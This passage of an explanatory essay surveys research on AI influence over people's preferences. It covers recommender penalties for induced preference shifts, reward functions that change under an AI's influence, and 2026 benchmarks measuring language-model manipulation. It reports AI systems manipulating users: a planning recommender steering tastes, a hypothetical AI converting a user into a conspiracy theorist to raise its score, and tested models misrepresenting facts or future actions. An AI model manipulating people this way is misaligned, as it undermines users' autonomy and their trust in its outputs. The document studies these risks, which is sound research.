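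"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" uses two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. The paper calls the second baseline "natural preference shifts". The ideal baseline would be the preferences of someone with access to all content and full control over how their tastes developed, but nobody can collect such data.

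The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum of three scores, which measured how engaging its items were under users' current, initial and natural preferences. The table shows average totals for simulated users.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
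| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead drew users towards one small set of tastes. They enjoyed what it showed them, but would not have enjoyed it before their tastes changed. The penalty largely prevented this change, but reduced current engagement by about 30%.

The higher scores in the last two columns are unsurprising, since the recommender trained on those same scores. More encouragingly, training on the network's predictions worked almost as well as training on the simulated users themselves, with scores of 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. But Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation that rewarded manipulating users, and real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

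The penalty also doesn't distinguish information from manipulation. If a smoker loses his taste for cigarettes after reading about lung cancer, his preferences have shifted just as a manipulated user's have.

### When influence changes the judge

An AI's influence may change the standards a person uses to judge whether that influence was good, which is a problem if the designer leaves the judgment to that person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem by modeling a person as having a different reward function for each state of mind.

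In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob gives 10 points to each step when the AI leaves him alone and −100 to each step when it shows him a theory. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he gives 100 points to each step with a theory and −100 to each step without one. If each step is scored by Bob's views at the time, leaving him alone for ten steps earns 10 × 10 = 100 points, while converting him with the first theory and then showing him more earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. An AI that maximises this total therefore converts him.

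In another example, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she feels energised and wants the nudges. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases the same way, but many people who would object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI might have. The table shows six of them and adds the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate living as one.

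| What the AI maximises | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Satisfaction by final preferences | Converts him | Makes him a poet | Nudges her |
| Satisfaction by initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Leaves her alone |
| Satisfaction by the preferences they would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Leaves her alone |
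| Satisfaction at each moment, without changing how preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Outcomes that no version of the person thinks worse than inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

Using initial preferences also has a drawback that isn't in the table. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, the AI keeps him one.

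One of the two objectives left out relies on a state of mind that the designer trusts, so the designer has to choose that state. The other has a horizon of one step, which protects Bob but still favours clickbait, because clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon would take that loss into account, but it would also give the AI time to benefit from converting Bob.

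The last rule in the table allows influence that every version of the person accepts, but for the heart patient it might allow very little. The figures might turn him into someone who values a long life above everything or into someone who dreads surgery, and each version might object to an answer that suited the other. In that case the oracle would stay silent, and its designers would face the original dilemma again.

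### Compared with what?

All these methods need a baseline for how a person's mind would have developed, or a judgement about which influence is legitimate. Path-specific objectives need a default action and a list of delicate states. The recommender penalty needs a safe course for preferences. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 framework defines influence as any difference from how a person's reward function would have developed if the AI had done nothing. The kitchen robot's bonus needs an account of the person's goals and, when there are several people, a decision about whose goals count.

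For an oracle, an empty output isn't a neutral baseline. A patient who gets no answer may search the web and find a page selling a miracle cure. If he already has a false belief, the baseline includes it, so correcting him counts as influence. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by contrast, tests whether AI assistants correct a user's mistake without being asked, and counts this as support for the user's agency.

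Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this objection, but reply that their method at least doesn't require designers to say which preferences are good. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and influences pull them in many directions. This is less reassuring if most people get their information from the same oracle.

In work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues describe safe shifts as deliberately conservative. They treat a large departure from these shifts as a reason to investigate, and accept that the penalty will sometimes discourage harmless changes. They also point out that existing systems give no positive or negative weight to changing people's preferences, which is itself a choice.

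Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that comparing an AI with inaction is useful for analysis even when inaction is hard to define in practice. They see that difficulty as a reason for more caution. They suggest letting people say directly which changes in themselves they would welcome. Diana, for example, could approve the nudges in advance. They also note that people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of a person should decide. AI assistants might do the same, though nobody could then prove that their influence was optimal.

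### Testing language models for manipulation

Some recent tests of language models look for manipulation in the text itself, which avoids the need for a baseline. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) rewrites prompts to add appeals to authority, urgency, social pressure or emotion while keeping their meaning similar. It gives each a "Manipulation Coefficient" between 0 and 1, calculated from a numerical representation of the text's meaning. Such a score doesn't depend on what a particular reader would otherwise have believed, so "halves the risk" would get the same score whether the patient reading it had already booked the operation or was about to refuse it.

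*CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models in longer conversations. GPT-4o, a language model, both plays the human user and judges the results. This makes it easy to run many conversations, but the test can't show how much a real person's beliefs would change.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings, from negotiations to work with software tools. The study varied whether the instructions required honesty or permitted manipulation, how much a model could gain by manipulating, and how hard the task was. Instructions and incentives mattered most when models had a reason to misrepresent what they would do later, while task difficulty mattered most when they had a reason to misrepresent a fact.

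Zaman and colleagues also ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each setting. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With just six models, any single correlation is unreliable, but the low average suggests that a model's rank in one setting is a poor predictor of its rank in another. A hospital that chose an oracle by its honesty in negotiations would learn little about which model was least likely to manipulate patients.
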